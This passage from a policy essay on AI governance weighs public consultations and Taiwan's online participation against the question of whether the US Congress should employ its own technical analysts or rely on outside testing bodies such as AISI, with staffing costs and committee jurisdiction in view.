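That seems harsh on Australia, which set up an expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. A comment may also have persuaded an official without leaving a trace in published documents. A small number of replies matters less if the aim is to find mistakes in a draft, because one engineer who spots a bad definition is more useful than many people who agree with it. But a consultation with 73 replies, mostly from academics, can't show what the public wants.

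*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), like Xiyue, would leave values to the public and technical work to experts. Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in government grew from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it introduced new ways to consult citizens online. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so the consultations probably explain only part of the increase. A simpler reform would require officials to publish the main objections they received and explain why they accepted or rejected each one.

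### In-house staff or outside bodies

Someone working for the legislature has to read the advice, the test results and the safety cases. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides come to him with no direction except that their boss wants to do something about AI. People who want Congress to employ its own experts think such aides need a colleague who knows which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, because otherwise a company will brief them.

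Those who think outside bodies are enough can point out that Congress already has two research agencies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, and could never match AI companies' salaries. It couldn't match AISI's resources either. Even the American government's testing centre gets only about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If an analyst costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $6 million would pay for 24. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked two questions a year, and each question took an analyst a week, answering them would occupy about 23 of them, leaving hardly anybody for long studies, let alone for testing models.

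The case for in-house staff depends heavily on whom the outside body answers to, and it is stronger in Washington than in London. AISI belongs to a government department and published its November letter at the Prime Minister's request. That is tolerable in Britain, where ministers write most laws and have to defend them in Parliament. Congress writes its own laws and often has to scrutinise the agencies that would supply the test results. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, members of both parties had to ask for the legal basis afterwards.

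Lawmakers with technical expertise would still face obstacles. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the June draft, has a graduate degree in AI. He and Lori Trahan still had to split their 269 pages into 11 bills, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Some Democrats want the new Congress to create a single committee on AI, where a few members could build knowledge over several years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea because they would lose jurisdiction.

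Congress could reasonably leave the testing to outside bodies and hire a small staff to question them. A staff of two dozen analysts couldn't have built Zero Energy, but any of them could have warned a senator that a setup mistake had given the models a head start.
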